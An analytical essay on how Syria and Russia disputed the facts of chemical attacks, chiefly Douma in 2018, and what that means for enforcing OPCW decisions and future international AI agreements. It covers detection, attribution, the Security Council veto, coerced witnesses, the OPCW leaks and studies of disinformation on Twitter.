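# AI-generated disinformation and the enforcement of international AI agreements: lessons from the denial of chemical attacks in Syria

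## What does enforcing an international ban involve?

The Chemical Weapons Convention bans its members from developing, making, stockpiling or using chemical weapons and requires them to destroy any they own. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which is based in The Hague and has 193 member states, implements the treaty. Syria joined in 2013, after a sarin attack on suburbs of Damascus killed large numbers of civilians, but its government went on using chemical weapons in the civil war. Syrian and Russian officials, and media friendly to them, responded to the accusations with denials, rival stories and attacks on the investigators. Their campaign shows how a government can resist a weapons ban by disputing the facts. It is also relevant to the agreements governments are discussing to limit AI itself, because AI tools can now produce false images, documents and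 arguments cheaply.

The dispute over Douma, a town near Damascus, shows the difficulty. Reports of a chemical attack there emerged on the evening of 7 April 2018, while the rebel group Jaysh al-Islam still held the town. Pictures of lifeless men, women and children spread on social media, and aid groups on the ground put the dead at 49 or more. Two days later, at the UN Security Council's *8225th meeting* (2018), the Russian ambassador, Vasily Nebenzia, described a video of a gas cylinder lying on a bed. It had supposedly come through the roof, yet the bed was intact, so in his view somebody had put it there before filming. "There can be no doubt that this production was staged," he said. He added that Russian specialists had found no nerve agent or chlorine in the soil, and that no resident had confirmed an attack. The US ambassador, Nikki Haley, told the same meeting that chemical weapons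 had again killed Syrian families and that Bashar al-Assad, Syria's president, was responsible. The UN envoy for Syria, Staffan de Mistura, could not verify either account and saw the disagreement as another reason for an independent investigation.

The next day, at the UN Security Council's *8228th meeting* (2018), the United States asked members to create a body that would find out who had carried out such attacks. The proposal failed, with twelve of the fifteen members in favour, Bolivia and Russia against, and China abstaining. OPCW investigators did not name the Syrian air force as the perpetrator until January 2023.

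### The four steps

Enforcement, as used here, has four steps: detecting a violation, attributing it, reaching a collective decision and penalizing the violator. Each step depends on the one before it, and under the Chemical Weapons Convention different people carry them out.

Detection means establishing that something forbidden happened. This is the job of the OPCW's Technical Secretariat, its permanent staff of inspectors, chemists and administrators. Ralf Trapp, a chemist, advised the treaty's negotiators and then worked at the OPCW for 13 years. His *Compliance Management under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (2019) describes most of the Secretariat's detection work as routine. States declare their stockpiles and certain chemical plants, and inspectors visit to check the declarations. They had made more than 7,000 such visits by 2019. Samples that need outside analysis go to accredited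 laboratories that must pass regular proficiency tests and keep a chain of custody, the record of who held the evidence at every moment since its collection.

The treaty has stronger tools for serious suspicions. In a challenge inspection, one member can demand that inspectors visit any site on another member's territory, and the OPCW's Executive Council can stop the inspection by a three-quarters vote within 12 hours. Members can also request a formal investigation of alleged use. When Trapp wrote, no state had invoked either procedure, even over Syria. He suggests that governments feared the political risk and worried that a botched first attempt would ruin the procedure for later use. So in 2014 the OPCW's Director-General, with the Syrian government's consent, set up an improvised team, the Fact-Finding Mission. Its mandate was to establish whether anyone had used chemical weapons in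 Syria, but not to identify who had used them.

The treaty's design left a gap in attribution, which means establishing who carried out a prohibited act. Trapp finds the text fairly vague even on who decides whether a state has broken the rules. Some negotiators wanted each member to judge for itself, and others expected the Executive Council to do it. In 2015 the Security Council filled the gap for Syria by creating the Joint Investigative Mechanism, a joint OPCW-UN team with a mandate to name perpetrators. The team blamed the Syrian government for some attacks and a non-state group for others. Its mandate ended in November 2017 after Russia vetoed the renewal. So when reports came from Douma five months later, international inspectors could say whether a chemical attack had taken place, but no international team had the job of saying who was behind it. At a special session in June 2018,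 OPCW members voted 82 to 24 to restore attribution, and the Investigation and Identification Team followed.

A collective decision must follow the investigators' report, which does not settle anything by itself. Trapp describes this decision as a political act that the treaty's drafters expected governments to base on evidence. Two OPCW bodies share responsibility for it. The 41-seat Executive Council handles day-to-day compliance and can set a deadline for a state to correct a problem. The Conference of the States Parties, in which every member has a seat, holds final authority. For its first 15 years, the Executive Council worked almost entirely by consensus, which kept members together but delayed contentious decisions. That consensus broke down over Syria. In November 2017, Iran and Russia sponsored a draft that questioned the investigators' integrity, while the United States, Colombia,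 Estonia and Saudi Arabia sponsored one that blamed Syria outright. The Executive Council agreed on neither.

The OPCW's penalties are modest. Under *Article XII* of the Chemical Weapons Convention, the Conference may suspend a member's rights under the treaty until the member complies, recommend that other members take collective measures, and in grave cases bring the matter to the UN General Assembly and the Security Council. It cannot order the use of force, and Trapp notes that this power belongs to the Security Council.

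The Conference first used these powers in April 2021. According to The Trench, a blog on chemical disarmament, nobody had invoked the sanctions provision in the treaty's previous 24 years. The Arms Control Association's *States Censure Syria for Chemical Weapons Violations* reports that the Executive Council gave Syria a deadline to meet a list of demands, that the Director-General reported in October 2020 that Syria had made no progress on any of them, and that the Conference then took away Syria's vote in the organisation. Naharnet's *Chemical weapons watchdog reinstates Syria's voting rights* (2026) reports that Syria regained its vote only on 9 July 2026, after Assad's fall in 2024 and after the new authorities had opened undeclared weapons sites to inspectors.

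That is a mild penalty for gassing civilians, and it came six and a half years after the Fact-Finding Mission first confirmed chlorine attacks. Governments have also acted outside the treaty. In January 2018, France launched a partnership whose members publish the names of people and companies under sanctions for chemical weapons use. Prosecutors in France and Germany reportedly opened criminal cases. Within a week of the Douma attack, the United States and its allies bombed suspected chemical weapons sites in Syria. Russia then asked the Security Council to condemn the strikes but lost the vote eight to three, according to the United Nations' *Following Air Strikes against Suspected Chemical Weapons Sites in Syria*.

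### The veto

Penalties that bind every state, including economic sanctions and military force, require a decision by the Security Council. Five of its fifteen members (China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States) are permanent, and the rest serve two-year terms. According to the United Nations' *Vote and Majority Required*, a decision on anything beyond procedure needs nine votes in favour and no vote against from a permanent member. A permanent member that dislikes a text but does not want to block it can abstain. The UN Charter requires a party to a dispute to abstain, but only on decisions about settling disputes peacefully. Russia, whose forces were fighting in Syria on the government's side, could therefore vote on enforcement measures.

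The Douma vote was Russia's twelfth veto on Syria and its sixth on chemical weapons, according to UN News' *Security Council fails to adopt three resolutions on chemical weapons use*. It blocked attribution, long before any question of a penalty arose. The Dutch ambassador, Karel van Oosterom, pointed out that a government that thinks an attack was fabricated has no reason to veto an inquiry into it.

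Nebenzia replied that he wanted an inquiry, but on other terms. He called the old Joint Investigative Mechanism a puppet of Syria's enemies, and he wanted site visits and careful preservation of evidence to be compulsory. Some of this was ordinary argument about method, but Russia's rival draft also gave the Security Council the job of deciding who was responsible, so a permanent member could have vetoed the finding of guilt as well as the punishment. The Russian draft got six votes, three short of the nine it needed. Ethiopia, Kazakhstan and Equatorial Guinea voted for both drafts, and the Ethiopian and Equatoguinean ambassadors said they simply wanted some mechanism to exist.

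The OPCW has no veto, which is why governments that wanted Syria named and punished took the matter there. Doubt can still affect its decisions, because members that are unsure may abstain. In the Conference, a contested decision needs two-thirds of the members present and voting, and abstentions are not counted. The 2021 suspension passed by 87 votes to 15 with 34 abstentions, according to the German broadcaster DW. Had the abstentions counted, 87 out of 136 would have fallen just short of two-thirds. In the Executive Council, a decision needs two-thirds of all members, so abstaining has the same effect as voting no.

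### What a denial campaign is for

Disinformation means false or misleading claims that someone spreads on purpose. A reporter who gets a death toll wrong by mistake is not spreading disinformation, and neither is a chemist who honestly doubts a laboratory result, even if a government later finds that doubt useful. Intent is the hard part to prove, because a single speech is not enough to establish it. A denial campaign is an organised effort to make people doubt whether a violation happened or who committed it. A staging claim is an assertion that the victims' side faked an attack to blame the accused, such as Nebenzia's account of the cylinder on the bed.

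Such a campaign can aim at three different results, and confusing them makes it hard to judge whether it worked.

One aim of disinformation is to make the audience believe a particular false story, for instance that rescue workers filmed actors in Douma. Such a story has to be coherent, and investigators can test it. If the cylinder did come through the roof, for example, the claim that the attack was staged fails.

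Another aim of disinformation is to create uncertainty. Several conflicting stories may serve this aim better than one coherent story, because the audience only has to conclude that nobody can know what happened, and refuting one story does not refute the others. Mallory Stewart describes something close to this in *Defending Weapons Inspections from the Effects of Disinformation*, which she wrote about Syria in 2021 while directing a centre for arms control cooperation at Sandia National Laboratories in the United States. She lists fraudulent and inconsistent videos, tales of child actors, invented testimony, and the use of small chemical attacks by terrorists to confuse the larger question.

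The remaining aim is to give an excuse to governments that would rather not act because they are allied with the accused state, trade with it or fear a wider war. These governments may know what happened but need a respectable public reason for inaction, and they can say that "the facts are in dispute". Better evidence does little to change their position, since they did not lack evidence, but it can make the excuse harder to use by making it sound foolish.

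Stewart thinks disinformation mattered most in Syria as an excuse. She writes that the confusion reduced public outcry and "excused political inaction". She concedes that Russia's veto might have shielded Syria even without disinformation, but argues that the world has got round such obstacles before, citing the sanctions on North Korea. The comparison is weak, because the permanent members all agreed to those sanctions, so there was no veto to get round. She also wrote that the international community as a whole had imposed no consequences on Syria, and three months later the OPCW suspended Syria's voting rights. Her distinction between persuading people and excusing them is still useful, though a voting record cannot show which occurred. When China abstained on the American draft in April 2018, for example, its ambassador asked for conclusions based on "substantial evidence", which a government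 would have said whether it had real doubts or wanted an excuse.

### Why the evidence has to satisfy rivals

A rule about AI would face the same problem. An international AI norm is a shared rule on how states may build or use AI, and it can be a binding treaty or only a public promise. In November 2024, for example, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that humans should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons, but they named no inspectors and no method for checking whether either country complies.

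Inside a country, a court can convict someone who still disputes the evidence, and the police will carry out the sentence. States have no such authority above them. Trapp points out that in international law they make the rules, prosecute, judge and punish, and are also the offenders. A finding that a state broke a ban therefore has force only if enough governments accept it, including some that distrust the accuser. Trust in inspectors matters even when no violation has occurred, because a state gives up a weapon on the understanding that its rivals have done so too. If it stops trusting the inspectors, it has a reason to rearm.

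Governments can vote to penalize a violation without the support of the accused or its protector. Russia never accepted the findings against Syria, but OPCW members still suspended some of Syria's rights in 2021. Such a vote depends most on governments that have no stake in the accused and no great trust in Washington. Trapp's requirements for technical evidence seem meant for these governments. A finding should bear directly on the legal question, come from generally accepted methods with known margins of error, and be judged against criteria agreed on beforehand. The OPCW's staffing rules have the same purpose. It must recruit as widely across the world as it can, and its staff may not take instructions from any government.

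The investigations in Syria met only part of this standard. The laboratory work followed procedures that the members had long accepted, but the Fact-Finding Mission was improvised. Its terms of reference were limited to what the Syrian government, and later Russia, would support. States had not all agreed on a standard of proof in advance, and in April 2018 the Security Council was still arguing over whether an inquiry should have to prove its case "beyond a reasonable doubt", as a criminal court does. The British ambassador, Karen Pierce, called that the wrong test for this kind of investigation. By the time Trapp wrote, he had seen the problems that improvising caused. When the mission reported on Douma in 2019, Syria and Russia disputed its choice of witnesses and laboratories and accused it of breaking the Convention's procedures, and the Secretariat had to defend its methods one by one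 against governments with a strong interest in the result.

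## How did the campaign to deny the attacks work?

The denial campaign grew once the Russian air force joined the war in September 2015. In April 2017, after a sarin attack on the town of Khan Sheikhoun, which the Joint Investigative Mechanism blamed on Syrian forces, the United States fired almost sixty missiles at Syria. From then on, any gas attack with many deaths could bring American missiles, so Syria and Russia had an urgent reason to make such reports look doubtful, as the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, points out in *Breaking Ghouta* (2019). This study of the siege around Douma documents many of the two governments' techniques.

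### Warnings in advance

On 13 February 2018 RT, Russia's state-funded international broadcaster, published a story about an anonymous tip-off. The source had supposedly told a Russian military office in Syria that jihadists had brought more than 20 cylinders of chlorine to Saraqib, a town in the north-west, and that White Helmets there were rehearsing first aid on pretend victims. The White Helmets, officially Syria Civil Defence, are volunteers who rescued people from bombed buildings in rebel-held areas and filmed much of their work. *#SyriaHoax, Part Two*, by the Atlantic Council's online-investigations team, DFRLab, compares the story with the rescuers' log for the day of the supposed rehearsal, which lists call-outs from 7:30 a.m. to 5 p.m. The log is not neutral evidence, because it came from Mayday Rescue, which trains the White Helmets, but it came with photographs, while RT's story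 relied on the tip-off alone.

A suspected chlorine attack hit Saraqib on 4 February, nine days before RT's story, and the OPCW later concluded that chlorine was likely used. Nobody reported a chlorine attack there after the story. The Atlantic Council thinks Russian officials probably spread the tip to cast doubt on the earlier attack and to have an answer ready for later ones, though it says a real source may have been wrong.

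Other warnings included specific physical details. On 17 March the Russian Ministry of Defence announced that American instructors had trained rebel saboteurs, that the saboteurs had detonators disguised as cigarette packets, and that 20 containers of chlorine had gone to two places in Idlib province. Six months later nobody had reported a chlorine attack in either place. Syrian state media also showed reporters a rebel chemical weapons "workshop" near Douma, which the Russian ministry cited as proof of planned provocations. OPCW inspectors later visited it and found no sign that anyone had made chemical warfare agents there. *What Happened in Douma?*, James Harkin's six-month investigation for The Intercept, reports that on 6 April, the day before the Douma attack, the Russian military again predicted that rebels would set off chlorine charges.

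A government that warns every few weeks that its opponents are about to stage a chemical attack will always have a recent warning to point to when a real attack comes. Few people check the earlier warnings about villages where nothing happened.

### Stories that could not all be true

The warnings had predicted a real gas attack by rebels, but after 7 April Russia denied that any gas had been used. On 8 April its military office in Syria offered to send specialists to collect evidence "to prove the fabricated nature of the reports", so it had reached its conclusion before collecting the evidence. On 13 April the Ministry of Defence said it could prove that Britain had helped to organise the incident, but it published no proof. Iranian and Lebanese outlets reported that Syrian troops had found the White Helmets' film studio, but the pictures came from the Facebook page of a film called *Revolution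 Man*. Hospital workers whom Russia presented to the press blamed smoke and dust. Paul McKeigue, a professor at the University of Edinburgh, speculated that rebels had murdered captives in a gas chamber and laid out the bodies, according to New Lines Magazine's *A Notorious Syria Conspiracy Theory Is Definitively Debunked*.

These accounts contradict one another. If patients were choking on smoke, they were not acting, and if rebels gassed their captives, somebody did use gas in Douma. The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) in Washington calls this method a "firehose of falsehood", a phrase from two RAND Corporation researchers, in which Russia puts out many stories, sees which one catches on and repeats it.

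The story that caught on most was about a video from an underground hospital, in which people hosed down children and gave them inhalers. On 13 April the ministry's spokesman called the video the key evidence for the Western accusations and then argued that it was staged. It was one of many pieces of evidence, which also included the dead in a nearby apartment building, two gas cylinders (one on a balcony, the other on the bed that Nebenzia described) and the testimony of local medics. The Atlantic Council could not establish whether the children in the video had inhaled gas. It thought frightened people might have hosed them down as a precaution, and noted that the other evidence would still hold even if the video was staged.

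The campaign could also cite real mistakes and moved evidence in support of its false claims. Early reports put the dead at over 150 and mentioned sarin, of which the OPCW found no trace. An opposition monitoring group attributed 25 deaths near a bakery to gas when shelling had caused them. RT correctly showed that somebody had moved some of the bodies between photographs. Forensic Architecture, a research group that reconstructs attacks from images, was close to certain that both cylinders had shifted from where they first landed. Harkin concluded that a Syrian army helicopter had dropped the chemical and that people had died of it, but also that activists had probably arranged some of the evidence for the cameras.

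### The attack on the rescuers

Few foreign journalists could enter rebel-held Syria, so the White Helmets' footage was often the main record of what had happened there, and their evidence had reached the UN Security Council. Discrediting the group would also discredit its future footage. Bloggers and state media accused it of belonging to al-Qaeda, hiring actors and stealing organs. The clip most often cited as proof of fakery showed rescuers holding a frozen pose. One team had made it for the Mannequin Challenge, a worldwide internet craze, and had labelled it as such.

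Bloggers and officials worked together to bring these claims to the Security Council. Vanessa Beeley, a British blogger who called meeting Assad her "proudest moment", presented accusations against the White Helmets at a conference in London the day after the Khan Sheikhoun attack. A month later Russia's deputy ambassador to the UN had her paper and slides circulated as a Security Council document, and eight governments wrote to rebut them. The Syria Campaign's *Killing the Truth* describes this episode and the role of Swedish Doctors for Human Rights, a group that both the Russian foreign ministry and the Syrian ambassador to the UN cited as an independent authority. The ethics chair of the Swedish Medical Association did not know of the group. The group's article accusing the White Helmets ended by thanking Beeley for her feedback, so the two apparently separate sources were connected.

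The Syria Campaign, an advocacy group that raises money for the White Helmets, leaves out facts that a fair critic would mention. Western governments funded the White Helmets. Harkin reported that ARK, the British-led contractor that branded and trained them, had also paid Syrian activists to make propaganda films against Assad, and that rescuers could work only where the controlling militia let them. He found no concrete evidence that anyone used the rescuers to gather intelligence. The funding, ARK's other work and the militias' control are reasons to check White Helmets footage against other sources, but they do not show that the group faked anything.

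### The witnesses

On 26 April 2018, while OPCW inspectors were still working in Douma, Russian diplomats held a press conference at the organisation's headquarters in The Hague. They presented an 11-year-old boy from the hospital video, his father, a doctor and another hospital worker, who all cast doubt on the attack. The OPCW had asked to interview the witnesses first, but Russia went ahead. Other medics gave similar accounts on Syrian state television.

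Some of those medics could not explain how their testimony came about until Assad's government fell on 8 December 2024. Two weeks later Abou Rahal (2024), in *Syrian medics say were coerced into false chemical attack testimony*, reported for AFP on interviews with two doctors and a nurse who had treated the wounded that night. All three said that the authorities had summoned them to national security headquarters. Mohammed al-Hanash, an orthopaedic surgeon, said his questioners told him that they knew where his family lived in Damascus. Hassan Oyoun, an emergency specialist, said an investigator had a gun on the table, pointing towards him. Muwafaq Nisrin, the nurse, appears in the hospital video helping a very distressed girl, and his family lived in Douma. He said he was told that no chemical attack had happened and that the authorities wanted to end the story so that the town could "turn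 a new page".

Hanash tried to say as little as he could. He told the investigator that he had been in the operating room, where nobody would have taken gas victims, and he blamed the milder breathing problems on the earth barriers around the hospital. The officers then asked all three to repeat their answers on camera, supposedly for a committee working with the OPCW. The next day Hanash saw the recording on state television. Somebody had cut passages and taken others out of context to suit the government's account.

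Intelligence officers made Tawfik Diab deny the chemical attack that killed his wife and four children. The attack killed 42 of the 47 residents of the apartment building, and he spent a month in hospital. In NPR's *Syrians can finally tell their stories about Assad's chemical attacks* (2025), he described how officers would call him in, show him photographs of the dead children and ask whether they were his. He said no, and that it was all fabricated. When Syrian or Russian television crews or other foreigners came, officers stood by while he repeated a rehearsed story that there had been no chemical attack and that terrorists and gunmen had killed his family. He kept this up for six years. Once he was sure that Assad had gone, he posted a picture of the children on Facebook with the caption "Martyrs of a chemical attack."

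These accounts come from only four people, who spoke after Assad's fall had made it safe, perhaps even advantageous, to accuse him. But reports of pressure on Douma's medics go back to the month of the attack. Informed Comment (2018), a blog on the Middle East, reported that Syrian officials had seized biological samples, forced medics to abandon patients and demanded the medics' silence. The new accounts also fit the conclusion that OPCW investigators published in January 2023, almost two years before Assad fell. The accounts do not prove that every witness lied. A nurse told Harkin in July 2018, with soldiers and a government minder listening, that the patients had only inhaled smoke, and he stood by this in a later message. He may have been right about the patients he saw.

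The coercion is also the best evidence that Syria intended to deceive, because a government that believed its own account would not need to threaten a father until he disowned his dead children. It is less clear what the Russian officials who presented Syrian witnesses knew about how Syria had prepared them.

### Western voices

Coerced testimony could mislead an honest reporter. Robert Fisk, a veteran correspondent of the British newspaper *The Independent*, visited Douma on a government press tour and interviewed a doctor who said that the patients in the video were suffering from smoke inhalation. Denial sites quoted Fisk, although crews from CBS and the Swedish channel TV4 in the same convoy found residents who said they had breathed in toxic gas.

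After the 2008 war with Georgia, RT's chief editor, Margarita Simonyan, complained that Russia lacked fluent English-speaking commentators. Liz Wahl, an RT presenter until 2014, later said that the channel chose its experts for their ability to deliver its message about Western hypocrisy. On Syria, RT could draw on the Working Group on Syria, Propaganda and Media, which academics at British universities had set up. According to Whitaker (2021), a former *Guardian* journalist and persistent critic of the group, its convenor Piers Robinson often appeared on RT. Celebrities also repeated the claims. Six days after the attack, Roger Waters of Pink Floyd told a Barcelona concert audience that the White Helmets were a fake organisation that made propaganda for jihadists.

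Officials also misrepresented the words of people who had not agreed to help. When BBC producer Riam Dalati tweeted in 2019 that activists had staged the hospital scene, the Russian embassy in London announced that he had admitted the attack itself was staged. He had made no such admission, and he offered no evidence for his claim about the hospital (The Intercept, 2019).

None of this shows that Fisk, Waters or the academics took orders from Moscow. Whitaker's *Denying the Obvious* (Al-Bab) describes the Western deniers as apparently sincere. Many of them remembered 2003, when the American and British governments justified invading Iraq with false claims about its weapons. They had good reason to distrust a new accusation against an Arab dictator, but they came to treat inspectors, journalists and laboratories as parts of one deception. Robinson defends his position and thinks his opponents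 are silencing him. Robinson (2021) recounts that after a journalist threatened to sue, an academic publisher cited legal and reputational risks and withdrew a chapter of his that had received three favourable peer reviews.

Some of Assad's opponents had doubts as well. One opposition reporter told Harkin he thought smoke had killed the people in the apartment building. Outsiders could also mistake a sincere believer for an agent. DFRLab's *#TrollTracker* (2018) identified a prolific pro-Kremlin Twitter account as probably the work of a Russian troll farm, an office where employees post under false identities. Within days the man behind the account gave an interview to Sky News, and DFRLab corrected its article.

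### Delay and leaks

Russian military police reached the apartment building on 9 April, two days after the attack. The OPCW's inspectors took a week to get to Damascus and, according to The Intercept, another week to negotiate safe access to the sites. By then CBS had filmed the cylinder on the balcony. The delay gave Russia and Syria two weeks in control of the scene, during which Russian specialists published test results that no inspector could check. The delay does not by itself prove obstruction, because Douma had just come out of a siege and was dangerous. Syria later failed in its duty to preserve the two cylinders, the most important evidence, and told the OPCW that an Israeli airstrike had destroyed them.

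The inspectors published their final report on 1 March 2019, almost eleven months after the attack. That year the Working Group obtained an internal document in which an OPCW employee, Ian Henderson, argued that somebody had probably placed the cylinders by hand. In October a second dissenter, Brendan Whelan, spoke at a private meeting in Brussels under the name "Alex", and WikiLeaks then published emails and drafts. The documents were real, and both men may have believed what they wrote. OPCW investigators later answered their technical arguments at length.

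Supporters of Assad presented the leaks as proof that the OPCW had suppressed the truth. Their main evidence was a 116-page first draft, mostly written by Whelan, which the OPCW had set aside in favour of a short interim report while analysis continued. According to New Lines Magazine, most of the supposedly censored material was in the published final report by the time Whelan went public. The claim spread anyway, because it now seemed to come from inside the OPCW rather than from a Russian embassy. According to Al-Bab, a *Newsweek* reporter who wanted to write about the "doctored" report told his editors that he had first seen the story on a Working Group member's blog, and he pointed to a *Mail on Sunday* columnist as a sign that it was worth covering. In April 2021 Russia hosted a UN event on the alleged cover-up and invited Aaron Maté of the American website The Grayzone to speak.

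### What the numbers measure

The leaks helped the campaign outlast the news coverage. The Atlantic Council found about 435,000 tweets containing the word "Douma" from 7 to 9 April 2018, and none of the ten most retweeted supported Assad. From 10 to 16 April it found 487,000, and Assad's supporters had written six of the top ten. Daily traffic fell from about 145,000 tweets to 70,000, so part of the change came from other people no longer tweeting about Douma. The second period also includes the American, British and French air strikes of 14 April, which angered many people who did not support Assad. CSIS takes the figures to suggest that disinformation dominated the conversation, but ten tweets are too few to show that.

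*Deadly Disinformation* (2022), by The Syria Campaign and the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, a research group that studies online extremism, tracks the disinformation over seven years. The researchers picked 28 people, outlets and organisations with a record of false claims about Syria, then used keywords to filter about 900,000 of their tweets down to 47,000 disinformation tweets. Of these, 19,000 were original posts, which other users retweeted more than 671,000 times, or about 35 times each. The volume peaked in 2018, and three official Russian accounts received 13 per cent of the disinformation retweets in April of that year. In 2019 the accounts wrote almost entirely about the OPCW's reports, and in 2021 they were still repeating claims about Douma. Because the researchers chose the 28 in advance, the study doesn't show how much of the whole conversation about Syria they accounted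 for. The researchers also acknowledge that the keywords catch some posts that are not disinformation.

The largest estimate of the campaign's reach comes from *Killing the Truth*, which predates the Douma attack. Graphika, a company that analyses social media, examined 12.6 million tweets about the White Helmets from ten busy periods in 2016 and 2017. It estimated that bots (automated accounts) and trolls (here, people who post under false identities) linked to Russian campaigns had reached 56 million people. The link to Russia is looser than this suggests. Graphika mapped the 12,352 best-connected accounts in the discussion and found that about half had also appeared in at least one other Russian disinformation campaign, but this could also be true of ordinary people who admire Vladimir Putin. Only 11 accounts were on a public list from the Internet Research Agency, Russia's best-known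 troll farm, though Graphika thought the true number was far higher.

Some of the campaign was certainly coordinated. The Syria Campaign found 21 accounts, supposedly in cities from Berlin to Chicago, that posted the same sentence about Khan Sheikhoun with the same video in the same second. One person or program must have controlled them, but the timing is not enough to identify the controller.

Nassetta and Fecht (2018), in *All the World is Staged*, looked for false accounts on Twitter after the Douma attack. They collected replies to President Donald Trump that contained phrases such as "douma staged", took a random tenth of the roughly 3,000 users and judged each one by signs such as a random username, a stolen photograph or clumsy English. They concluded that 16 to 20 per cent of the denial messages came from false accounts, and that Russia was almost certainly behind them. Among accounts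 created in the week after the attack, the share was nearly half. They concede that their judgements were subjective, and Twitter had already deleted millions of suspicious accounts, which may have lowered the count. Even so, most of the accounts in their sample that denied the attack probably belonged to real people.

Western officials overstated the activity of Russian trolls. After the air strikes the Pentagon announced a 2,000 per cent increase in Russian trolls within a day. DFRLab found no support for this, and the German Marshall Fund's *The Syria Swarm* measured a rise of 35 per cent among the pro-Kremlin accounts it tracked. DFRLab did find that posts combining "Syria" and "false flag", meaning an attack that one side carries out to blame the other, rose from 1,500 on 7 April to 24,800 the next day. The posts came from a mixture of Kremlin supporters, Assad supporters, the far right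 and conspiracy theorists.

All these studies count messages, which doesn't show whether the messages changed anyone's mind. Estimates of reach usually add up the followers of each account that posted, including people who never saw the post. Some people who share a claim already believe it, and others share it to mock it. When DFRLab searched for "cui bono" ("who benefits?"), a favourite argument of Assad's defenders, some of the posts came from journalists disputing it. In a 2018 study summarised by the Atlantic Council, Kate Starbird and colleagues at the University of Washington mapped the Twitter users who linked to anti-White Helmets websites. They found a small, very active core around RT, Sputnik and a few conspiracy sites, and its members seldom interacted with mainstream news. Much of the traffic may therefore have gone to people who already believed the claims.

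The claims sometimes spread beyond the campaign. Nassetta and Fecht found two tweets with similar claims on the official account of a Republican committee in Jackson County, Missouri, and a senior party official confirmed that the account was real. They could not trace where the committee had found the claims. Researchers in these studies did not question the same people before and after they saw the campaign, so they could not tell whether it changed anyone's mind.

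## Did the denials stop governments from acting?

Mallory Stewart thought the denials did help stop governments from acting. In a 2021 essay, she called the campaign "an almost unmitigated success" for Syria and argued that disinformation was a significant difference between this case and others in which governments had found a way around a veto. If she is right, governments held back partly because they, or their voters, were unsure of the facts. If her concession about the Russian veto matters more, they would have done much the same without disinformation. Governments' decisions between 2013 and 2026 provide some evidence for each view.

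### The British vote of August 2013

On 29 August 2013, eight days after the sarin attack on Ghouta, the suburbs east of Damascus, the British prime minister, David Cameron, asked the House of Commons to support a military response in principle. He lost by 285 votes to 272. The motion would not have authorised bombing, since Cameron had promised a further vote after UN inspectors reported. Britain's Joint Intelligence Committee had advised him that the Syrian government was very probably responsible and that no other explanation was plausible, but he admitted to MPs that nobody could be completely certain. An amendment from the Labour opposition, which called for compelling evidence of Syria's guilt before any action, also failed.

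Doubt about who had fired the rockets was part of the debate, but it came mostly from the memory of the Iraq war. Ten years earlier Tony Blair's government had gone to war over weapons that did not exist, and Cameron told MPs that this had poisoned public opinion. Syria and Russia were already blaming the rebels, but their campaign was still small. The Russian air force did not enter the war for another two years.

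Cameron lost the vote by thirteen, so seven MPs changing sides would have reversed the result. Thirty of his own Conservatives voted against him, some because they feared being drawn into a civil war, whoever had used the gas. Almost any of the MPs' reasons for opposing him could therefore have decided the vote. It is impossible to rule out that Syrian denials swayed a handful of MPs, but there is no sign that they were the main cause.

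Syria still faced consequences after the failed vote. President Barack Obama asked Congress to approve American strikes, and before Congress voted, Russia proposed that Syria give up its chemical weapons. Stewart notes that Syria agreed to join the Convention because of the threat of military action. It admitted to a large weapons programme that it had previously denied, and international teams removed and destroyed about 1,300 tonnes of declared weapons and ingredients. Russia kept blaming the rebels for Ghouta. The deal worked without agreement on who was guilty because the United States had made a credible threat and Russia wanted to prevent the strikes.

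### Bombing before the findings

The two American-led attacks on Syria came before any international body had named a culprit. In April 2017 President Donald Trump fired missiles at a Syrian air base within three days of the Khan Sheikhoun attack. The Joint Investigative Mechanism did not blame Syria until 26 October. The next year the United States, Britain and France struck a week after the Douma attack, hitting a research centre in Damascus and two sites near Homs, according to CSIS. OPCW inspectors had not yet reached Douma, and the organisation's investigators took almost five more years to blame the Syrian air force.

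These were the harshest penalties anyone imposed on Assad's government for using gas, and denial did not prevent them. The three governments relied on their own intelligence and did not need anyone else's vote. Unlike Cameron, Theresa May, the British prime minister in 2018, did not seek Parliament's approval. She ordered the British strikes while MPs were on holiday and later told them that speed and secrecy had been necessary. She may also have feared that she would lose a vote, as Cameron had. If so, doubt had some influence on how Britain made the decision, but it did not change the decision itself.

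Acting quickly made it easier to accuse the investigators of bias. When the Investigation and Identification Team published its Douma report in January 2023, the Russian foreign ministry said that the team's task had been to justify the "aggression" of the three countries. EA WorldView, a site that covers the Syrian war, points out that the ministry called the team illegitimate and refused to cooperate with it, but did not challenge its detailed findings. The evidence, which included 66 witness statements and 70 environmental and medical samples, does not support the accusation. But a government that already distrusted Washington could see that the bombing had come before the proof, and might well have wondered whether an inquiry could still reach a different answer.

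The strikes were also small. They did not threaten Assad's hold on power, and American commanders took care to avoid Russian soldiers. Fear of war with Russia explains this restraint better than doubt does, because the governments that ordered the strikes were sure who was responsible.

### What the public believed

Stewart's claim about public outcry is harder to test because opinion polls do not measure outcry. They do show that many people blamed Assad but did not want to punish him.

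In a Pew Research Center poll at the end of August 2013, 29 per cent of Americans favoured US airstrikes against Syria in response to reports that its government had used chemical weapons, and 48 per cent opposed them. Pew also asked whether there was clear evidence that the government had used chemical weapons against civilians, and 53 per cent said there was, while 23 per cent said there was not. About a week later CNN asked a softer question, whether it was certain, likely or unlikely that the government had done so. More than 80 per cent chose certain or likely, yet 59 per cent opposed a resolution in Congress to authorise strikes.

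Much of the gap between 53 and 80 per cent probably comes from how the questions were worded. Someone can think Assad's forces carried out the attack and still find the proof less than clear, and a denial campaign has the best chance of reaching such people. But doubt about Syria's guilt cannot account for most of the opposition to strikes. Fewer than one in five of CNN's respondents thought Syria was probably innocent or had no opinion. Even if all of them opposed the resolution, about 40 per cent of the public must have blamed Syria and still opposed the resolution.

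Party loyalty had a much larger effect. In 2013 the *Washington Post* and ABC News told respondents that the United States had determined that Syria had used chemical weapons, and asked whether they would support missile strikes. Twenty-two per cent of Republicans said yes. In April 2017 the same pollsters asked about Trump's strike, describing it as retaliation for a chemical attack by the Syrian government, and 86 per cent of Republicans supported it. Support among Democrats was 38 per cent in 2013 and 37 per cent in 2017. The pollsters presented Syria's guilt as fact both times, so the change among Republicans had little to do with the evidence. Part of it may reflect that the 2017 strike had already happened and was over in minutes, but this did not raise support among Democrats.

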